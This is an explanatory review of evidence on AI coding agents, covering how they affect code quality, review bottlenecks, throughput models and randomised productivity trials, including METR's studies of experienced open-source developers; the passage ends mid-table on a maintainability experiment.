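# Coding Agents, Code Quality and the Review Bottleneck: What the Evidence Shows

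## How software changes are made, and what the amplifier claim says

AI coding agents are systems built on large language models that carry out programming tasks in many steps. They read a program's files, edit them, run the tests and try again, with little or no human help. They began to spread in early 2025; earlier AI coding tools mostly suggested the next few lines as a person typed. Developers who adopt agents write far more code, but researchers disagree about how much more finished software results and how its quality changes. Many people think agents act as amplifiers, so that well-run projects benefit more from them and badly run projects get into trouble faster. Testing this view requires naming the stages a change to a program goes through before anyone uses it, because an agent may speed up one stage while adding work at another.

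### From request to release

Suppose a small company sells software for sending invoices, and a customer asks for the invoice page to show when payment is due. Someone at the company adds the request to a shared list of tasks on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. Each entry in the list is called an issue.

The request doesn't specify whether the date should read "5 December" or "12/5", whose time zone to use, or what the page should show if an invoice has no due date. It is an underspecified request, meaning one that leaves open choices that affect whether the result is what the requester wanted. Once someone settles those choices, the resulting version is called the specification.

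A developer then edits a separate copy of the program and saves the work as commits, which are bundles of related edits that the team can later undo. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that others can inspect before accepting it. This inspection is called code review. A reviewer who wants something fixed first can make a change request, a formal demand for revision. Once the reviewer is satisfied, someone merges the pull request, which makes it part of the shared version of the program. The customer sees a due date only after the company packages this and other merged changes into a release.

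If the new page breaks, the team may revert the change, which means undoing it after the merge. Churn is the rewriting or deletion of new code soon after it is merged. Throughput is how much work the team completes in a given time, such as the number of pull requests merged per month. Delivery instability is how often the team's released changes fail or need unplanned repair.

### Three kinds of tool

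AI tools enter this sequence at different points. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts them into three generations. The first was autocomplete. GitHub launched Copilot, which suggested code as the developer typed, in June 2022. Autocomplete speeds up writing lines of code but none of the later steps.

From early 2025, agents could also work beside a developer. The developer describes a task, the agent edits several files and runs the tests, and the developer watches, corrects and approves its work. The developer remains responsible for putting the code into the program.

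Other agents work alone. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that developers can assign issues to. The agent runs in the cloud, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and submits a draft pull request for the developer to review. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, people still turn pull requests into finished projects and releases, so a slow human stage can limit the gains from using the agent.

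The two kinds of agent are no longer clearly distinct. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, and the two uses differ in the size of the task and how closely the developer watches. This complicates the evidence, because researchers can only identify agents by the traces they leave. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) dates a project's adoption from its first agent-written pull request. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and dated adoption from the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file. A developer who runs an agent privately and submits the code under their own name may leave neither trace.

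### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft in 2012 for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers sorted 570 review comments by subject, only 14% concerned defects, and most of those pointed out small logical errors. Another 29% suggested improvements to readability or coding practice, and the next largest group was questions and answers about what the change was for.

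The people they interviewed also valued review for its effect on the team. A reviewer learns how an unfamiliar part of the program works and can maintain it when the author is away. The author picks up conventions, and colleagues hear about changes before the changes surprise them. Knowledge can spread quickly this way. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites research in which information reached up to 85% of the participating developers after an average of three reviews.

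Review also protects the program's design. Google's guide for reviewers, *What to look for in a code review*, says the most important thing to cover is the overall design of a change. This includes whether the pieces fit together and whether the change belongs in the program or in a shared library. Judging this depends on knowing the program. In the Microsoft survey, 82% said that reviewers familiar with the files gave different feedback, mainly by commenting in more depth.

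Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can now serve every goal of code review, including spreading knowledge, since an agent can write an explanation of each change when it merges. Monperrus concedes a real risk of losing the informal conversations that spread unwritten knowledge, and recommends that teams replace them with mentoring and pair programming. The paper argues from existing results and contains no new experiment. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments dealt with defects or code improvement, while human reviewers also asked about intent, discussed tests and passed on knowledge. The review tools of 2025 were therefore doing a narrower job than human reviewers, though the study doesn't show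 what later tools could cover if teams set them up for it.

### A second date routine

Suppose every page of the invoice program already uses a routine, formatDate, to turn stored dates into readable text. An agent working on the due-date issue overlooks formatDate and writes its own eight-line routine, formatDueDate. The new routine works, the tests pass and a busy reviewer approves the change.

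A year later the company starts selling in Germany and needs dates in the German style. A developer changes formatDate, which updates every page except the invoices. Somebody has to notice, find the second routine and change it too. Technical debt is this kind of extra future work, caused by code that works now but is hard to change.

The second routine also alters the program's structure, because the designers meant one place to control how dates look and now there are two. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, a guide from a company that sells such agents, describes the same pattern, in which agents write helper routines that nearly duplicate existing ones and later agents find and copy the duplicates. Architectural drift is the gradual departure of a program's structure from its intended design as changes like this accumulate. Some researchers use the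 term more narrowly. *Warnings* (2022) reserves "erosion" for changes that violate the intended design, and "drift" for changes that add decisions the design never included. If the design requires all dates to go through formatDate, the new routine is erosion; if the design doesn't specify how dates are formatted, it is drift. In a project without a written design, the two are hard to tell apart, so the broad sense is more useful.

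The example also suggests why the quality of the existing code might matter. If a tidy program has one well-named date routine and a written instruction to use it, an agent will probably find it, but if a program already has four such routines, the agent may well add another.

### The claim as an equation

The best-known source of the word "amplifier" is a Google survey, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), but the idea needs a more exact form before data can count against it. One such form is:

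change in outcome = b0 + b1·AI + b2·(AI × prior quality)

Here AI is 1 for a team that adopts the tools and 0 for one that doesn't. Prior quality is a score for the team's engineering before adoption, set so that the average team scores zero. b0 is the change that would have happened without the tools. The effect of AI on a team with quality q is b1 + b2·q.

In this invented example, the outcome is a score for how easy the program is to change (higher is better), and quality runs from −1 (worst) to +1 (best). If b1 is −1 and b2 is 3, adopting AI lowers the average team's score by one point, raises the best team's by two and lowers the worst team's by four. The effect is positive only for teams with quality above one third.

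The full amplifier claim is that agents help teams whose prior quality is high and harm teams whose prior quality is low. For this to be true, b2 must be positive, and the crossing point, where the effect changes from harm to benefit, must fall within the range of prior quality found in real teams. If b2 is positive but every team benefits, teams with higher prior quality only gain more than the others. If b2 is zero, the claim is wrong, whatever the size of b1. For outcomes where higher is worse, such as reverts, b2 must be negative instead.

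Good teams may improve faster than bad ones even without AI, so an analyst estimating b2 would normally add a separate term for prior quality. Otherwise, b2 will include that difference. The estimate also depends on whether changes in complexity are measured in points or percentages. A 30% rise adds 30 points to a program that scores 100 and 300 points to one that scores 1,000, so AI looks far worse for the messier program when measured in points, even though the percentage effect is the same.

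People often support the amplifier claim with evidence for a weaker one, such as that more code at the same defect rate means more defects in total. A team that merges 100 pull requests a month and reverts 4% of them has four reverts; at 200 pull requests it has eight. The code has not become worse, and the doubling does not depend on its prior quality. This pattern may be common. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and matched human contributors through 90 days of maintenance. None of the agents imposed a higher maintenance burden per line than the humans, although revert rates ranged from half the human rate for Codex to 1.3 times for Devin. Even if the burden per line is equal, the total burden grows with the number of lines.

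Another claim is that code gets worse on average. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* found that after adoption, static-analysis warnings (possible problems found by a program that checks code without running it) rose by roughly 18%, and cognitive complexity, a computed score of how hard code is to follow, rose by roughly 39%. Both figures are estimates of b1, and they would be the same whether every project got equally worse or the bad ones got much worse while the good ones stayed the same.

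*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which notes that earlier studies report only average effects, is the closest thing so far to a direct test of b2. The researchers split the same projects by whether the repository, the store of a project's files and their history, contained written instructions for AI tools. Among projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent, complexity rose 53% without such files and 27% with them. An amplifier would produce that pattern, but the evidence is weaker than the two percentages suggest. Instructions for AI are not the same thing as prior code quality, and the researchers recorded them at the end of the study period, so some teams may have written theirs after adopting agents. The gap could also be due to chance. On the logarithmic scale of the analysis it is about 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the two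 estimates were independent. (The two groups share comparison projects, so the true standard error may be somewhat different.) The researchers call the result hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

### Comparing adopters with everyone else

Nobody can observe the same project both with and without an agent, so these studies use difference-in-differences. For example, a project might have 100 warnings before it adopts an agent and 150 six months later, while a similar project without an agent goes from 80 to 100. The first project gained 50 warnings and the second gained 20. If the first would also have gained 20 without the agent, the agent accounts for the other 30. To estimate b2, an analyst does this calculation separately for well-kept and badly kept projects and compares the results.

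Real projects adopt at different times, and the staggered version of the method uses those differences in timing. Suppose project A adopts in March, B in June and C never. B can serve as a comparison for A until June, and C can serve for both. But the analyst must not use A as the comparison for B in June. If the agent is still adding ten warnings a month to A, and B's count also jumps by ten when B adopts, the subtraction gives zero and the agent looks harmless. Econometricians call this a "forbidden comparison", and *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) surveys how older methods end up including it. He and colleagues avoid it by fitting a model only to months in which a project had not yet adopted Cursor. The model predicts each adopter's outcome without the tool, and they subtract that prediction from the actual outcome.

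All of this assumes parallel trends, meaning that adopters and the comparison group would have changed in parallel if the adopters had not adopted. A constant difference between the groups, such as adopters always having more warnings, cancels in the subtraction. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption. They can also match each adopter to similar projects, as He and colleagues did for 806 adopters using activity, age and programming language.

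The estimate is biased if another difference between adopters and comparison projects changes at the time of adoption. For example, a team that has just won funding may hire three people, begin a rewrite and adopt an agent in the same month. If warnings then go up, the method attributes the whole rise to the agent. Matching on past activity won't catch this, because the team's past looked ordinary. A new model that every project starts using at once cancels out, but a new testing policy that only adopters introduce does not. The comparison projects may also use other AI tools without leaving a trace, in which case the estimate is the effect of one tool relative to current practice, not relative to work without AI. A test of b2 faces all these problems within each quality group, where there are fewer projects.

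### What the measures miss

The outcome a study measures can matter as much as its method. Using data from more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026, Demirer and colleagues estimate that adopting all three generations of tool multiplies lines of code by 17.3, pull requests by 2.5 and releases by 1.3. Pass-through is the share of a gain in code writing that shows up as finished or released software. A study that counts only lines or pull requests can't measure it.

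| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | Volume of code | Whether anyone needed it; deleting code can be the better work |
| Pull requests merged | Units of accepted work | Their size, which an agent or a team policy can change |
| Review time | Delay before merging | Whether a short review means an easy change or a careless reviewer |
| Reverts | Failures serious enough to undo | Faults that people repair with a new change, and code that works but is hard to change |
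| Churn | Early rewriting | Whether the rewriting was repair or planned improvement |
| Static-analysis warnings | Possible faults that a checker recognises | Errors of purpose or design; some warnings are false alarms |
| Cognitive complexity | Branching and nesting | Duplication and misplaced code; the total also grows with the program unless analysts adjust for size |
| Releases | Software that reaches users | How much each release contains, and whether anyone uses it |

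Nearly all of these measures would miss the second date routine. It adds eight lines and one merged pull request, which count as output. The review is quick, nobody reverts working code, and the routine is too short to change the complexity score much. Even a tool that looks for duplicates may miss it. SonarQube, the checker that He and colleagues used, usually marks a block only if it contains at least ten consecutive duplicate statements or 100 duplicate tokens (the words and symbols of code). The problem the routine causes appears after a year, well beyond the 90 days for which *Not All Agents Are Equal* tracked each change.

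## Why more code need not mean more finished software

Speeding up one step of a process helps only as far as the other steps allow. Several models formalize this idea, but their predictions of how much of a gain in code writing should reach users differ widely. Most of the difference comes from how well extra code can make up for scarce human effort and how good the code is when it reaches a reviewer.

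### Amdahl's law and weak links

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. The same arithmetic works for any job with several steps. If a fraction f of the total time goes on one step, and a tool makes that step s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

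*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code takes roughly 25–35% of development time. The rest goes on review, understanding requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If the share is 30%, a tool that doubles the speed of writing and testing makes development as a whole 1.18 times faster, and one that did this work instantly would make it 1.43 times faster.

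This assumes that the same people do every step and can put the time they save into the next job. The result can be worse if some people only write and others only review. Suppose a team's writers produce 10 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 12. Doubling the writers' output to 20 raises merged work by only 20% and adds eight pull requests to the review backlog every week. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes code review as this kind of bottleneck, using the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, in which the slowest step limits the output of the whole process.

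Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is about quality instead of speed. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product is worth little unless every step goes right, so its expected value depends on the chances of success at each step multiplied together. Suppose an agent raises the chance that the coding step goes right from 80% to 90%. If a team has a 90% chance of getting all the other steps right, its chance of a good product rises from 72% to 81%. If it has only a 50% chance, the rise is from 40% to 45%. The better team gains more percentage points, though both gain 12.5% in relative terms. The model can therefore explain why good teams gain more from agents, as the amplifier claim says, but it can't explain why agents would harm bad teams.

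Charles Jones used a similar idea in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011) to help explain why some countries stay poor. A problem in one industry, such as electricity, holds back every industry that depends on it. Demirer and colleagues cite Jones's later result that fully automating tasks that make up a share s of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − s). If s is 30%, the limit is 1.43, the same as in Amdahl's law.

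### The layered model

Demirer and colleagues apply the weak-link idea to six layers of software production: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each layer after the first, the output of the layer below, X, combines with human effort at that layer, H. For example, turning commits into a pull request takes decisions about which changes belong together. The layer's output is

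Y = (a·X^r + (1 − a)·H^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here, *a* is the weight on X. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is zero, the two inputs combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without more wheels. When σ is above 1, much more code could largely make up for a lack of reviewing.

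The paper's estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. With equal weights the function becomes

Y = (0.5·X^−3 + 0.5·H^−3)^(−1/3)

If X and H are both 1, Y is also 1. If X then doubles while H stays the same, the sum in brackets becomes 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and Y rises 21% to 1.21. As X grows without limit, its term approaches zero, the sum approaches 0.5 and Y approaches 1.26. The first doubling of code therefore provides most of the gain that code alone can provide. After that, output grows only about as fast as human effort.

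Other elasticities give these results, again with equal weights and H fixed:

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain in Y when X doubles | Gain in Y when X is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | No limit |

The choice of elasticity matters only moderately if the amount of code doubles, but enormously if it grows much more than that. Since agents can multiply lines of code many times over, a forecast of their effect on finished software depends heavily on the elasticity chosen. At an elasticity of 0.5, the function gives exactly the same gains as Amdahl's law.

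### Where the 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to developers who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so in the model any gain at a higher layer must come from the increase in lines. Starting from the measured rise in lines, and assuming the same weight and elasticity at every layer, they searched for the pair of values that best reproduced the measured rises at the other five layers. The weight determines how quickly the gain fades overall, while the elasticity determines where it fades, with a low elasticity putting most of the loss at the first step.

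The best fit was an elasticity of about 0.25 and a weight on X of about 0.75, so the equal weights used above are only an illustration. Putting the rounded values back into the formula gives the right-hand column here:

| Layer | Measured rise | Rise in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
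| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all the evidence for a low elasticity comes from the first step, where a 228% rise in lines shrinks to a 51% rise in files. If the calculation starts from files instead, an elasticity of 1, which implies no ceiling on output, fits the remaining four layers about as well as 0.25 does. So the estimate relies on lines of code, the easiest of these measures to inflate. The researchers answer that autocomplete users accept or reject each suggestion, which should limit padding. They also call their production function "highly stylized" and the exercise suggestive. The exercise is reasonable evidence that code and human effort are complements somewhere in the chain, but weak evidence about review in particular.

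The calculation also assumes that human effort at the later layers stays fixed. In practice, a developer who saves two hours of typing can spend that time reviewing. The researchers acknowledge this and say they left it out because the full problem has no simple solution.

The fitted model underestimates the effect of agents. It implies that even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%, yet agents working beside developers raised them by about 20%. The paper's explanation is that agents also help to produce files, commits and pull requests, so their output passes through fewer human stages before release. In the fitted model, doubling lines of code raises releases by 8%, while doubling pull requests raises them by 25%. We therefore can't use an elasticity estimated from 2022 autocomplete to set limits on tools that act at later stages of the process.

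### When reviewers send work back

The layered model tracks how much code reaches each stage, but agents may also change the quality of that code. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), AI affects both developers' productivity and the quality of what they submit, which can create a bottleneck at review.

Suppose reviewers send back a share p of pull requests at each round of review. Every pull request gets one review, a share p gets a second, a share p² gets a third, and so on, so the average number of reviews per pull request is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). That average is 1.15 if p is 13% and 1.33 if p is 25%. Chen and Stratton found that developers opened 23% more pull requests after firms adopted agents. If p also rose from 13% to 25%, the total number of reviews would rise by about 43%.

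Waiting times grow faster than the number of reviews. If a single reviewer takes an hour per review on average and is busy 60% of the time, the simplest queueing model gives an average of 2.5 hours from joining the queue to the end of the review (one hour divided by 0.4, the share of time the reviewer is free). With 43% more reviews, the reviewer is busy 86% of the time and the average rises to about 7 hours, almost three times as long. Each pull request also goes through the queue more often, so its total time in review rises from about 2.9 hours to 9.3.

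This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real team. It assumes the following:

- Pull requests arrive at random, and the reviewer takes them in order.
- Review lengths vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) around an average that doesn't change.
- A second review takes as long as the first, and has the same chance of ending in rejection.
- Every pull request merges in the end, and the time that authors spend on revisions doesn't count.

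The result also depends heavily on how busy the reviewer already was. If the reviewer was busy 40% of the time, the same increase in work makes each pass through the queue only 1.4 times as long. If the reviewer was busy more than about 70% of the time, they can't keep up and the queue grows without limit.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analysed a team whose members either do a task by hand or check an AI's draft of it. Some errors escape the check and return later as repairs. In their example, a manual task takes about an hour. An AI-assisted task takes half an hour to check, and 15% of these tasks also need a long repair, which brings the average to 0.85 hours per task. The AI saves time on average, but it can make the queue longer because one long repair delays everything behind it. If 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, their formula gives an average wait of about 50 minutes for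 manual work and 60 minutes with AI. Above 0.76 tasks per hour, the AI-assisted queue is shorter, because a team close to capacity benefits more from any saving in average time.

The difference is small at 0.6 tasks per hour, where a task takes about 1.8 hours either way, including work and waiting. The paper's more worrying result is that reviewers skip riskier drafts when the queue is long. In its model, they check a draft only if its risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises as other work piles up. In one worked example, making risky drafts more common raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers let more drafts of middling risk through unchecked. A bottleneck may therefore make review more careless without increasing waiting times.

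### If agents review, or drafts get better

All these limits depend on human effort staying scarce. Demirer and colleagues include a parameter for how much AI output a person can review with a given amount of effort. If this parameter became infinite at some layer, nobody would need to review that layer, and the next layer that still needs people would set the limit. Reliable automated review or drafts that need less checking could raise the parameter.

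The queue example gives the opposite result if pull requests still rise by 23% but reviewers send back 5% of submissions instead of 13%, and a review takes 48 minutes instead of an hour. The reviewer is then busy 54% of the time, less than before the team adopted agents, and each pass through the queue takes 1.7 hours instead of 2.5. Bartolucci and Vivo give a general condition for AI to reduce a team's load: the time people spend checking plus the expected time they spend on repairs must be less than the time the task would take by hand. A tool that writes a draft in seconds may therefore still not reduce the load. Checking and repair times can both change with each new model, so a bottleneck measured with the agents of 2025 may not exist with those of late 2026.

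### If firms reorganise

Firms can also change where people check the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that lets AI carry out several steps in a row, with a person checking only the final result. Adding a step to the chain adds no checking, but makes it more likely that some step will fail.

Suppose a job has four steps, a check always catches a failure, every check takes equally long, and the AI can try again for free. If the AI succeeds at each step 60% of the time, checking every step takes an average of 4/0.6 = 6.7 checks per finished job. Checking only at the end takes 1/0.6^4 = 7.7, so the firm should check every step. At a success rate of 80%, checking every step takes 5 checks and checking only at the end takes 2.4, so the firm should check only at the end. The better AI therefore reduces checking by 25% if the firm keeps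 checking every step, and by 63% if it switches. Gains can stay small for a while and then jump when the firm changes how it checks.

A final check doesn't catch every problem in software. For example, someone who checks that the invoice page shows the right due date won't notice that the agent wrote a second date routine instead of reusing the existing one.

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that firms can reorganise. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that technologies with many uses, such as computers, pay off only after firms invest in training people and redesigning how they work. These investments take time and money immediately, but productivity statistics mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity therefore falls or stagnates at first and rises later, which gives the curve its J shape. For example,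 a software team that spends three months writing automated tests will release less during those months, even though the tests may later let it accept agents' work with much less checking.

In an article from MIT Sloan, the university's business school, Demirer also said that gains in finished software were small because people still work in ways that predate AI. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* makes a similar case and predicts that restructuring, training and better tools will bring larger gains fairly soon.

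Some firms seem to be adjusting. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November 2026 revision of Chen and Stratton's paper, which estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. (This figure is unrelated to the 43% in the queue example.) The revision also simulates software output to 2031. If review stays at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off, and if review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These simulated results are not reliable forecasts, but in the model the speed of review matters far more than most discussions of coding tools suggest.

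Small gains today are consistent with the J-curve argument, but they would also appear if the large gains were never going to arrive. The argument is testable only if it makes a prediction that could fail, for instance that users gain more over time even when the tool stays the same. Demirer and colleagues have some evidence against this prediction. Among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release, the gain in commits declined and then stabilised, and rose sharply only when a stronger model came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model didn't change, saw no later rise. Better models explain this pattern more easily than users' learning does. But the study followed individual developers for about 30 weeks, whereas the J-curve concerns whole firms, often over many years.

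A more informative study would compare firms that already had good tests, clear specifications and spare reviewing capacity with firms that didn't. If either the J-curve argument or the amplifier claim is right, the first group should gain more from agents. The J-curve argument also implies that the second group can catch up by making the same investments, so the gap should shrink over time.

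## Randomised trials with human developers

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who uses AI, or on which tasks, so they don't have to assume parallel trends. Only a few such trials exist, and nearly all used tools from 2025 or earlier. Their results range from large speedups to a slowdown.

The early trials mostly tested autocomplete and chatbots on small, self-contained tasks. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, put their speedups at 21–56%. The largest speedup, 56%, comes from a 2023 trial in which 95 freelance programmers wrote a simple web server, with or without GitHub Copilot. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The smallest speedup, 21%, comes from a trial with 96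 developers at Google. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, point out that this result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the developers' skill and familiarity with the task.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether such speedups carry over to real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

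Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including revisions after code review. Because they defined the tasks before randomisation, AI couldn't improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pull requests.

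The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI increased completion time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The estimate comes from this regression:

log(time) = a + b·AI + c·log(predicted time without AI)

The variable AI is 1 for tasks where AI was allowed and 0 for the others. The percentage effect is e^b − 1, so a 19% slowdown means b is about 0.17. The last term adjusts for task difficulty. The AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance, and the raw averages would have shown a 34% slowdown.

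Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have guessed 80 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate is 119. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were fairly good at judging how long tasks would take relative to each other. Their predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6 both with and without AI.

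### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well. AI slowed them down more on kinds of task they had done before.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
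- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions.

The projects' quality standards increased the work needed to deal with unreliable output. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In a separate preliminary test, METR found that agents working alone could often write the core of a change in these projects but left out documentation, tests or required formatting, which a developer would have to add before merging the change.

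Checking explained only part of the slowdown, however. In the screen recordings the researchers labelled, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Together, these took roughly 15 of 119 minutes, less than the 19-minute slowdown even before subtracting any coding time the AI saved. Developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

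Another possibility is that the developers saved time at first and lost it in review. They spent 15 minutes on revisions after review when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests.

The slowdown remained in most checks on the method. It was similar when the researchers measured time from screen recordings instead of self-reports, and when they left out developers who had failed to finish some of their tasks. The evidence on whether practice with the tools helps is weaker. Developers didn't get faster over their first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer initially thought to have more than 50 hours showed an apparent 25% speedup with AI, which suggested that skill might take longer to build. But after publication a second developer reported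 having over 100 hours, and adding that person's tasks reduced the speedup to about zero.

This result fits poorly with the amplifier claim, under which AI should help well-run projects most. The projects in the trial were well run, and AI still slowed their developers down. It might have slowed developers on badly run projects even more, in which case b2 would still have the right sign, but the trial included no such projects. The trial also measured speed, not the quality of the resulting program, and the developers' long experience may explain more of the slowdown than the state of their code does.

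### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The design was mostly the same, but the trial was larger, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 were new, and some worked on smaller and younger projects. Pay fell to $50 an hour.

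| Group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect. There is better evidence that the effect changed. On the logarithmic scale, the returning developers' estimate is 0.37 lower than the first trial's, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.16 if the two trials are independent. (They aren't quite, because ten people took part in both.)

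METR nevertheless calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. If a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, the true average saving is 25%. The trial would measure a saving of only 10% if the developer submitted just the first 70.

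The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back large open-ended tasks and tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

Other problems in the follow-up are harder to correct for. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then struggled to say how long the task had taken. Some produced different amounts of documentation or tests depending on whether they could use AI. One finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to the no-AI group.

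METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, which seems right given how many tasks developers withheld, but how much larger is unclear. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates what the speedup would be if the missing tasks and developers were included. Its estimate is 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, compared with about 6% in the sample as a whole.

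The design is hard to repair. If METR chose the tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, but the work would be artificial again. If it assigned each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, even more might refuse. METR has also tried methods without randomisation. In one exploratory note, METR (2026) estimated time savings from a month of Claude Code transcripts from only seven of its own staff.

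### Felt speed since then

Developers' estimates of their speedup from AI are now far higher than any speedup measured in a trial. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The returning developers' 18% reduction in time is equivalent to working 1.2 times as fast. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in speedup, since the survey was later, had different participants and included the tasks that developers kept out of the trial.

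But the first trial showed that such estimates can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. The survey's respondents also said that in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its first group, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's staff, who presumably had that slowdown in mind, gave lower estimates of the change in value than any other subgroup.

It is unclear why people misjudge this. One explanation is that AI makes work feel easier, and people mistake less effort for less time. Some developers in the first trial said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they may have been getting some benefit from it other than speed.

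### When someone else inherits the code

*Echoes of AI* tested whether AI-assisted code is easy for other developers to change later, which completion time doesn't measure. First, volunteers added a feature to a small Java web application, with or without AI. Then 75 new volunteers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. If AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, the volunteers who received it should take longer or leave it in worse condition.

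Between October 2024 and January 2025, 151 people completed one of the two tasks, and 95% of them were professional developers. The most common tools in the first phase were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. Nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

Borg and colleagues compared four measures in the second phase. CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has known signs of poor structure, such as deep nesting. Test coverage is the share of lines that the automated tests run.

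| Measure | Inherited AI-assisted code (40 people) | Inherited code written without AI (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

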